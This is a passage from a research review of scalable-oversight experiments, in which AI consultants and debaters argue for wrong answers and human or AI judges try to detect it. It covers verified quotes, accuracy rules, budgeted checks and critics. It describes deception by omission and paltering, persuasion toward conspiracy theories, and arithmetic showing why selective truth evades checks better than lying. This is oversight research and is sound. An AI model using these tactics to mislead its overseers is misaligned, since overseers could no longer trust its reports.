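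The judges in both sessions were suspicious and patient, but they looked in different places. In "Muck Man" the judge asked for the text next to a quotation the consultant had already used, and that text contained the contrary passage. In "The Cool War" the judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, but the evidence was in between. Asking for the text next to the arrest would have revealed the complaint within a few lines.

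Random sampling would seldom have made up for this. An average-length story in these experiments would fill about 55 blocks of 500 characters, the most a consultant could quote in one speech. If the decisive passage is in one of them, a judge who asks for ten different blocks at random has about an 18% chance of getting it. The judge also has to recognise that the passage matters. Early in the session on "The Cool War", the consultant quoted a line in which the invoice ends up in Pashkov's pocket, but the judge had not seen the later scene and had no reason to think the line was important.

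### What went wrong in the mistaken sessions

Michael and colleagues read every human consultancy and debate in which the judge chose wrongly, and labelled the causes. A session could have several labels, so the categories overlap.

| Label | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a wrong-side consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
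| Wrong-side advocate played on the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the right-side advocate | 20% | 38% |
| Right-side advocate failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

Judges got 26% of the 96 consultancies wrong, or about 25 sessions. About 19 of these mistakes came from consultants arguing for the wrong answer. In about 13 of those 19 (52% of all mistakes), the judge failed to extract key evidence, so this failure occurred in about two thirds of the successful deceptions. Only about six mistakes came from consultants arguing for the right answer, and in about five of those the consultant failed to present important evidence. Most mistakes on either side therefore involved a passage that the judge never saw.

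Judges rarely failed through haste. They stopped after one round in 8% of the mistaken consultancies, compared with 25% of the mistaken debates.

Khan and colleagues analyzed their experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in a similar way, reading the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong human verdict. In consultancy, judges again erred most often by failing to elicit key quotes from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause of error was a weak case from the debater arguing for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotes.

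The agreement is reassuring, since one experiment mostly used students as consultants and the other used an AI. But in both, the researchers assigned the causes afterwards, when they knew the right answer and could read the story, so they could easily see which passage a judge should have asked for. The labels show that decisive evidence existed and stayed hidden, but not whether any reasonable questions would have brought it out.

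### Whether more questioning helps

Longer conversations don't consistently help judges, although they should if missing evidence causes most errors. For AI judges, extra rounds helped somewhat in the consultancies of Khan and colleagues but not in those of Kenton and colleagues. In Khan and colleagues' debates, extra rounds didn't help, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after the second round.

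Michael and colleagues measured how much information human judges gained per round, counting a move from 50% confidence to certainty in the right answer as one bit. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies. Judges in consultancies could ask questions for many rounds and learn almost nothing on average, because some consultants moved them toward the right answer and others moved them away from it.

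Khan and colleagues tested live questioning most directly in debates. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. AI judges became less accurate when a model questioned the debaters. The researchers had expected questioning to help, since it lets a judge steer the discussion towards whatever is still unclear. They could not make the same comparison in consultancies, because someone questioned the consultant in both versions.

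People's own accounts of what worked may also be unreliable. Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could chat with an AI did better on hard questions than either people or the AI alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the AI had contributed. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, in 399 attempts at exam questions testing factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who had asked the AI nothing. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a right answer.

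Recchia and colleagues suggest that the original success came partly from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they did not. A team that does this can outperform both of its members even if no one catches the AI in an error. The figures show that good results from a person and an AI together are weak evidence that the person's questioning was effective. They do not show that the questioning did harm, since harder questions naturally lead to longer conversations.

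The pattern disappeared on QuALITY stories, which were too long to read in the five minutes participants had. The number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy on these stories. Participants could rarely know the answer already, so the strategy didn't help them.

### AI judges and missing information

People at least seem able to look for gaps, but AI judges often miss them even with the source in front of them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Developers commonly check such notes with an AI judge that reads the transcript and the note. The judge's task is much easier than in a consultancy, because nothing is hidden from it.

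The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. They tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in what it had to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

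The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Half of the versions were told to check only that the transcript supported everything in the note, so they did poorly on omissions, as expected. But the versions that were also told to look for missing information scored at most 0.63. The best of them scored only 0.68 even on omitted facts that the researchers graded as critical.

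Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check. The judge can compare an invented symptom in the note with the transcript, but a missing symptom leaves no phrase to compare. They tested this by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note, so that it had a specific fact to look for each time.

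The researchers implemented the idea both as a series of separate steps and as a single prompt produced by an automatic optimiser. The table shows how often each method flagged a note shown without its clean twin.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges, giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judges asked for a yes/no verdict on completeness | 40–42% | 32% |
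| Listing and checking facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The judges in the second row flagged many notes with omissions, but they also flagged nearly a third of the perfect ones. A high detection rate can therefore be misleading, because these judges had become more suspicious in general without getting much better at telling the two apart. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes had a similar effect. Listing the facts helped the judge separate good notes from bad, though the judge still missed well over half of the omissions. About a third of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from checking each fact separately.

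Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else. If an examination finding was removed from a note but the conclusion still referred to it, the judge usually saw nothing wrong. A consultant can produce the same effect by mentioning a damaging event in passing and omitting the detail that makes it damaging, as the consultant in "The Cool War" did with the arrest.

These results depend partly on the judge. The eight versions all used models from one family, without extended reasoning. Under those conditions the optimiser's prompt scored only 0.55 on omissions, so much of its later success must have come from letting the model reason at length. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight versions with a Gemini model, which was still much worse at catching omissions than additions. With one of those versions, however, it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions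 and raised few false alarms.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task and material were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

The repair does not apply directly to consultancy because it starts from a list of everything in the source, which the judge cannot read. The judge could only list what it would expect to find there if the other answer were true, and ask about each item. This is close to the tactic of inventing a rival version of the story. The judge asks specific questions instead of making an open request, but the questions cover only the facts it thinks of, and the consultant still answers them.

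### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Judges who notice that evidence may be missing don't always become less confident. In one of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues published, the judge wrote at the end that key evidence could have been left out for all they knew, but still gave the consultant's answer a probability of 98%. In another, GPT-4 told the judge that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. The judge replied that if the AI could lie then it was all over, and gave GPT-4's answer a probability of 99%. Both consultants happened to be arguing for the correct answer, so both judges scored well, but a consultant arguing for the wrong one could have replied just as smoothly.

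These are single cases, but they are consistent with Farina and colleagues' laboratory games, in which receivers were too optimistic. People can know that someone has selected the evidence and still adjust too little for the selection.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) looked for the same failure in AI judges. The judges read a claim and evidence about it, then ruled whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The main test used 150 real-world claims whose evidence was labeled as conflicting in the dataset. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, forbade judges to pick one side in such cases, and gave three examples.

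A panel of three AI judges, deciding by majority, nevertheless ruled one way on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Four newer models, judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel ruled that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96%, so a supervisor who kept only confident verdicts would have kept this one.

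Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence for each claim was seriously two-sided. Two of the four models gave answers that passed the study's validity checks. Those two recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier wrongly ruled for one side. On claims where a one-sided ruling had been correct, they reported a conflict less than 12% of the time. So in most of these errors, the model could identify the conflict when asked directly but had not reflected it in its verdict.

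The judges made the same kind of mistake at a similar rate when the evidence was insufficient to settle the claim. That is closer to a consultancy judge's position, where the judge has seen a few passages and does not know what the rest contain. The judge usually has to pick one of two answers, with no "insufficient" option, but it can still report a probability near 50%.

Several remedies reduced the one-sided rulings without eliminating them. Having the model break the problem into parts helped, but some of the gain came from the model labelling more one-sided evidence as conflicting, much as the medical judges caught more omissions by also flagging more notes that had nothing wrong with them. The rates also depend on the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence. Xu tried to have people re-check those labels but did not finish.

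A medical judge that overlooks a missing fact needs a list of specific things to look for. The fact-checking judges already had the evidence on both sides and could often describe the conflict correctly, so getting more passages from a consultant would not have corrected their verdicts.

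## Limiting and checking what the advocate says

A consultant can usually answer a judge's questions without revealing the passage that matters, so researchers have tried restricting what the consultant may say or giving the judge some way to check it. These measures reduce fabrication substantially but omission much less. A judge who misreads a check can also do worse than with no check at all.

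### Verified quotes

Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only quotes that a program had verified. To find out how much the verified quotes contributed, they ran three versions of each protocol with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. Advocates could use only arguments in their own words, only quotes, or both.

The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, much less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone, in both consultancy and debate. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a graph. Khan and colleagues conclude that an advocate for the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that any freely written text helps it persuade. This makes sense for questions about a story, because an advocate for the right answer can often quote a sentence that settles the matter, while an advocate for the wrong answer has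 to explain why a sentence doesn't mean what it seems to.

This comparison is too limited to show that judges should see only quotes. It involved no people, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed too readily with consultants in the ordinary version. Removing the arguments may have helped partly by giving that judge less to agree with. Khan and colleagues kept both arguments and quotes in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

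Verified quotes help by limiting the evidence a consultant can use. Without them, a consultant could invent a version of the story in which its answer is true, and a judge who had never seen the text could not tell. Demanding more passages than actually support a wrong answer, as in the 20-passage example, works only if the consultant cannot make up the rest.

But the program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text. It does not show what comes a few lines later, whether the character speaking is lying, or how many other passages support a different answer. The consultant in "The Cool War" won with a genuine quotation. The check also helps only if judges act on the result, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite their instructions.

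A citation guarantees even less, because it only shows the judge where to look. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, the instructions required consultants to give a web address with every piece of evidence they highlighted, but also told them to "use sources strategically to support your position". The consultants still deceived their judges in most sessions where they argued for the wrong side.

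### Telling the advocate to be accurate

Another restriction is to instruct the AI to say only true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), using conversations with Americans about conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people whose rating was between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half, and everyone rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

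In the first two experiments, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. One used the model with its safeguards removed, and the other used the standard model, as OpenAI released it. In the third, the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told the standard model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model and instruction | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
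|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accuracy rule | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The rule made the standard model about 60% less effective at promoting a theory and barely affected how well it argued against one. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the AI was told to promote a theory but didn't try, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

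Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to this change of sides, but their averages suggest a more even split. If belief fell by 14.4 points in the 14.8% of conversations where the AI changed sides and rose by 4.6 overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points where the AI followed its instructions. Weaker persuasion in those conversations then accounts for slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6. The 7.8-point figure is also more relevant to consultancy, since a consultant determined to win would not change sides.

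Most of what remained was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The AI could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. It hardly needed to make things up even when it was allowed to. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. It is a little puzzling, then, that conversations in which the AI obeyed the rule were any less persuasive. The rule asked for logical as well as factual accuracy, which may have made the AI argue in a less one-sided way.

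The third experiment was exploratory and had no separate preregistered plan. The rule also works only if the model has accurate information and follows the instruction. In a fourth experiment, compliance varied among four newer models that were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of its conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

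GPT-5.2's reluctance may not extend to other subjects. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the slightly older GPT-5 never stopped defending a false answer about physics, logic or general facts. A judge asking about an obscure document would be unwise to count on the advocate refusing to defend a false answer.

An accuracy rule is also hard to enforce. Jones and colleagues had raters label the statements in their conversations, and the raters agreed least about which ones were true but misleading. When the analysis controlled for the other labelled features, only flattery and misleading statements were still associated with successful persuasion. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an advocate could follow an accuracy rule and still use some of its most persuasive tactics.

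Leaving facts out is only one way to mislead with true material. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models three true facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. The test covered 160 scenarios and twelve models or model settings.

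The institution's goal rarely changed which facts the models included. Even the most selective model, Llama 3.1 8B, left out the equivalent of only one more unfavourable fact in every eleven scenarios. But every model moved favourable facts nearer the front and described the evidence in more flattering terms, such as calling a cost "just" $8,900. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek v4, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 17 percentage points.

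So models given a goal do not always leave facts out. But these models had only six facts to fit in, and nobody had told them to win an argument. A consultant with a 27,000-character story and room for a few quotations has to leave out nearly everything. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only the summaries, not whether readers made worse decisions because of them.

### Checks on a budget

An instruction works only if the advocate obeys it, whereas a check can catch one that does not. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied checking with a game called MixTalk, played by two language models. The sender takes the part of a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and the receiver has to estimate them all. A game goes as follows:

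1. The sender states values for as many attributes as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive message. Each value it states costs it a little.
2. The receiver may check some of these values. Half of the attributes are checkable, such as a coding test score, and half are not, such as teamwork. The receiver can make between two and eight checks, depending on the game. Each check has a cost, and some are unreliable.
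3. The receiver estimates every attribute and earns more for accurate estimates, minus what it spent on checking.
4. The sender earns more when the receiver is accurate about some attributes and when it gives high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any value the sender stated, it loses its whole reward for persuasion.

Five models played both roles. The best senders were mostly weak receivers, and vice versa. Kimi K2 Thinking, which invented values freely, was the strongest sender when the game had 12 attributes. With 24, receivers caught it more often and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it. Grok adapted to the larger game by leaving out 50% of the attributes, weighted by importance, compared with 8% in the smaller game.

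To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. In one, there were no checks and stating a value carried no penalty. In the other, the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

Without checks, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When its disclosures were guaranteed to be true, it almost stopped fabricating and instead mentioned only attributes that made it look good. Despite these omissions, the receiver's estimates were most accurate with guaranteed truth, less accurate in the ordinary game and least accurate without checks.

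This is encouraging, but the receiver knew the full list of attributes, so it could notice when a seller said nothing about the service record. It also knew from the rules how the attributes tended to go together and what the sender stood to gain. It could therefore make a sensible guess about each missing attribute, or even treat silence as bad news, as in the unravelling argument. A judge in a consultancy who has never seen a story has no such list of its scenes. The comparison also used only one pair of models.

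Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok 4.1 Fast as a receiver. For each game in the tournament, they found the receiver that had done best against a given sender. They summarised how often these receivers had checked each kind of claim and how many checks they had used. They added this summary to Grok's instructions, along with a limit on checks.

| Change after adding the guidance | 12 attributes | 24 attributes |
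|---|---|---|
| Receiver's overall score | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Worst-case gap to the best receiver in the tournament | −5.1% | −23.6% |
| Saving on the cost of checks | 3.1% | 18.7% |

Most of the gain came from spending less on checks, not from better estimates. The test also replayed the senders' original messages, so senders couldn't respond when the receiver checked less. They might have lied more if they had noticed the change.

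### Why lies are easier to find than omissions

Some arithmetic shows why checks push an advocate from fabrication towards omission. Suppose a consultant makes ten claims, two of them false, and the judge can check any five. If the judge picks at random, the chance of catching at least one false claim is

$$1-\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{56}{252}\approx 78\%$$

Now suppose the consultant says nothing false but leaves out two contrary passages from a source of 100. A judge who reads five passages at random finds at least one of the two with probability

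$$1-\frac{\binom{98}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}=1-\frac{95\times 94}{100\times 99}\approx 10\%$$

The judge would have to read 53 of the 100 passages to reach 78%. The judge can improve the odds of catching a lie by limiting how much the consultant says, but the odds of finding an omission depend on the length of the source. If the source had 1,000 passages and still only two contrary ones, reading five at random would turn up a contrary one just 1% of the time.

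Penalizing lies gives the consultant more reason to omit facts instead. Suppose two false claims would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 90% if the judge doesn't notice them, but a consultant caught lying always loses. With five checks, the judge misses both lies only 22% of the time, so a consultant that lies wins about 20% of sessions, compared with 40% if it tells only selected truths. A consultant that wants to win will therefore tell selected truths, and the judge will find nothing wrong when checking its claims.

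### When passed checks justify acceptance

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out a rule for when a person who keeps questioning one AI has heard enough to justify accepting its claim. The rule borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover it does not trust. The running example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts.

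The analysis requires a fixed claim that is definitely true or false. For every check that counts as evidence, there must be a known limit q on the chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer carries out the check correctly. The limit has to hold whatever the AI replies. The reviewer must also carry out each check correctly with probability at least c, even if the AI presents its answers in a confusing way. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

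$$\bar q=1-c(1-q)$$

The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after n passes, where n is large enough that $\bar q^{\,n}\le\delta$. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. If each check exposes a false claim half the time and the reviewer makes no mistakes, requiring five passes reduces that probability to about 3%.

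Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, because an honest AI may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. If an honest AI answers adequately with probability at least $a$ each time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only $(ac)^n$.

Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser draws one at random each time and compares it with the original records. If a single requirement is broken, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule that meets every requirement is then practically zero. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and would miss the broken requirement at most 1% of the time. Random checks are efficient when a false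 claim has many flaws, or when one test can expose any flaw, as some tests in mathematics can.

Ordinary follow-up questions count in this calculation only if they have a known chance of exposing a false claim. A reviewer may still use them to pursue suspicious answers, alongside random checks. If only half of the organiser's questions are random draws, the number of passes needed roughly doubles, to 665.

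The analysis explicitly excludes contested judgements and tasks whose evidence is unavailable. It also cannot show that a source is correct, and it assumes that someone can justify the values of q and c. The first obstacle to applying it to a consultancy is that the judge lacks the complete list of requirements and the original records, both of which the organiser had. Numbered text and a trustworthy quotation program would partly fix this, because the judge could draw passage numbers at random. But if two of 100 passages were contrary, the rule would call for 149 draws, more than the number of passages in the source. Many questions about a story also have no single passage that proves an answer false.

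No human reviewers have tested the rule, and the researchers' simulations, in which one AI challenged another, did not use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions but was instructed to defend wrong ones, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of those wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

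Haiku did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions were much harder and Sonnet answered them as well as it could. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, and 25% of its right ones. Haiku probably could not check these answers for itself, and its challenges showed no sign of separating the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Whether a few checks can do harm

A small experiment from 2026 found that a few checks made judges of debates worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented worlds. The judge could not read the descriptions of these worlds, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with 318 debates in each cell.

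| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The increase for the larger judge is too big to be explained by chance, at least with one or two checks. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, since most of its differences could be due to chance. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates.

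The judges saw the same debates with and without checks, so the checks did not change how the debaters behaved. A judge who understood the checks could have ignored them and done no worse. The harm must therefore have come from wrong answers to the judge's questions, or from the judge misreading correct ones.

In about 60% of the cases where checks misled the larger judge, the model answering its questions had rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly so. One judge asked whether a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the country had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the model answered no. When checks misled the smaller judge, in about 80% of cases it had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then concluded that this debater was right.

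The experiment had no consultancy condition, and its overall result may not apply to consultancy. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so checks could hardly improve its accuracy. Judges in consultancies make far more mistakes, which leaves more for checks to correct. In MixTalk, the receiver did better with checks. A check would also add much more to a fabricating consultant's risk of being caught than to a debater's, because the debater's opponent already exposes its lies.

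The smaller judge's mistake, however, could be more dangerous in a consultancy. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and assumes that an honest consultant's claims always pass a check, while a dishonest one's pass only 60% of the time. After five passes, the judge's belief that the consultant is honest should be

$$\frac{1}{1+0.6^5}\approx 93\%$$

If the dishonest consultant misleads only by omission, its claims also pass all five checks, and the judge's belief should have stayed at 50%. The checks were accurate, but they tested for fabrication, and the judge took the result as evidence that the consultant had left nothing out. In a debate, an opponent can at least point out that a confirmed statement is irrelevant.

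## Adding a critic or an opposing advocate

A second AI that has read the same source can point out that a verified statement is irrelevant and quote the passage that the consultant left out. The judge then doesn't have to guess which question would reveal that passage. The second AI may be an opponent that defends the other answer or a critic that is free to agree with the consultant.

### What an informed opponent adds

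An opponent changes what silence means. A dishonest consultant gains by hiding contrary evidence, but an opponent gains by showing it. Suppose that every wrong answer has a damaging passage against it, that no right answer does, and that an opponent finds and quotes such a passage 80% of the time. If the opponent comes up with nothing, a judge who started at 50% should believe the consultant's answer with probability

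$$\frac{1}{1+0.2}\approx 83\%$$

In the earlier example, a consultant's own silence raised the judge's belief to only 56%.

The gain shrinks if the opponent is weak or can bluff. If the opponent finds only one in five damaging passages, its silence is no stronger evidence than the consultant's was. If it finds four in five but also persuades the judge with baseless objections to 30% of right answers, its silence raises the judge's belief in the answer to 78%, and an objection lowers it to 27% instead of zero.

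Milgrom showed in 1981 how a buyer's scepticism can force a single salesman to disclose everything. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which he wrote with John Roberts, examines when competition can have the same effect on parties who try to sway a decision-maker with verifiable information. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject and to see through their strategies. In some other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica give a condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

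A debate between two answers meets this condition, because the true answer always has an advocate. If the judge is about to accept B when A is true, A's advocate gains by proving A and will do so if it can. The judge only has to believe what an advocate has proved, without knowing how much evidence exists or guessing what an advocate's silence means.

The condition "if it can" may not hold. If each advocate may quote three of the 20 passages in the earlier example, the judge sees three passages for each answer, whichever is true, so counting them doesn't help. Adding an opponent therefore does not remove the limit on space. It helps when the two sides' best passages differ in quality, or when one advocate can show that the other has quoted something out of context.

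*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason for having two sides, based on the incentive to search for evidence. In its model, finding evidence takes effort, and the organisation can pay people only according to the decision it reaches, not for their effort or the evidence itself. If one investigator looks into both sides and finds evidence for each, the evidence cancels out, and the organisation makes the same decision and pays the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

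Suppose that each search finds evidence 30% of the time and that the organisation acts only when it hears evidence for just one side. An investigator paid whenever the organisation acts earns the bonus 30% of the time after searching one side and 42% of the time after searching both, so the second search adds only 12 points. An advocate paid when its own side wins raises its chance of a bonus from zero to 21% by searching, even if a rival is searching too. The organisation can therefore get both searches done with smaller bonuses if it hires two advocates. If it could judge the quality of the search directly, it would not need two advocates. A consultancy does worse than either arrangement because it gets only one of the two searches done.

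### Hearing both cases without a reply

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each advocate can reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these two differences by adding intermediate designs to their experiment with hidden stories. All the figures come from the same 433 questions and the same retrained judge.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
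|---|---|
| One consultancy | 68% |
| A consultancy for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultancy for each answer, read together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side sees the other's first speech | 77% |

Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a 60% chance after hearing B's. Only one answer can be right, so 60% for B implies 40% for A. Averaging 80% and 40% gives A 60%, and the judge picks A. A judge who is too ready to agree adds about the same amount to both answers' ratings, so the excess cancels in the average.

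Even a judge without this bias should do better with two cases than with one. Suppose the strength of a case varies from question to question with standard deviation σ, and that cases for true answers are stronger by μ on average. A judge who hears one case can do no better than accept it when it exceeds the midpoint. A judge who hears both picks the stronger. If the variations follow a normal curve and are independent, the two accuracies are

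$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. An accuracy of 68% with one case implies about 75% with two, which is what Arnesen and colleagues found for double consultancy. About seven of debate's nine points over consultancy are thus what a judge would gain from comparing two cases that ignore each other.

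That leaves at most two points for rebuttal, and a difference in training may account for some of those. The debaters had trained to win debates, while the speeches in double consultancy came from a model trained to win as a lone advocate. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates.

The replies often had little substance. In one debate about why a family was travelling through space, one side quoted a mother's plan to build a community and the other quoted the grandfather's boast about making a hundred million dollars. In the second round, each side accused the other, in almost the same words, of misreading the quotation. A judge who could not read the story had no way to tell which accusation was fair.

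These advocates came from a small model of 8 billion parameters, so the result is limited evidence about rebuttal in general. Training the advocates made the judge more accurate in debates but not in consultancies, even when the judge read two consultancies together. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-documented one, so a model that faces an opponent in training has less to gain from making unsupported claims.

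### A critic who may agree

Double consultancy and debate both need a second answer to defend. When an AI writes a computer program or a plan, there may be no obvious rival, but another AI can still say whether the work is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested this arrangement, which it calls debate although the second AI is a critic. A session went like this:

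1. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer of its own.
2. A copy of that model read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and gave its reasons.
3. Both spoke in two further rounds, without seeing each other's speech for the current round.
4. A weaker judge labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer alone. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Judges could see every problem and answer in full.

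The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives little credit for accepting everything. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the answers deserving that label that receive it. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 averages the result over both labels:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},\qquad \text{macro-}F_1=\frac{F_1^{\text{correct}}+F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}$$

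If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy → critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 → 0.83 | 99% → 98% |
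| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 → 0.91 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 → 0.77 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 → 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 → 0.74 | 67% → 53% |

The critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the top three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Gains of up to about three to five points in those two could have gone undetected.

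Nearly all of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later reported more figures from these experiments. For the larger Qwen pairing, those figures imply that the judge accepted about 62% of wrong answers in consultancy and 33% with a critic, and about 95% of right answers in both.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even one who guesses. Elasky and colleagues replied that guessing would explain only about 1 of the 14 points for this pairing. The gains in plain accuracy are smaller but still clear, at 7.6 points for this pairing and about 11 for each of the two pairings with puzzles.

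The gain from adding a critic also depends on how badly the judge does without one. The original instructions told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Removing these warnings for the larger Qwen pairing raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed the score with a critic, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Some judges had responded to the warnings by inventing counterexamples to correct programs. With a stronger judge and the original instructions, the gain was 3.3 points.

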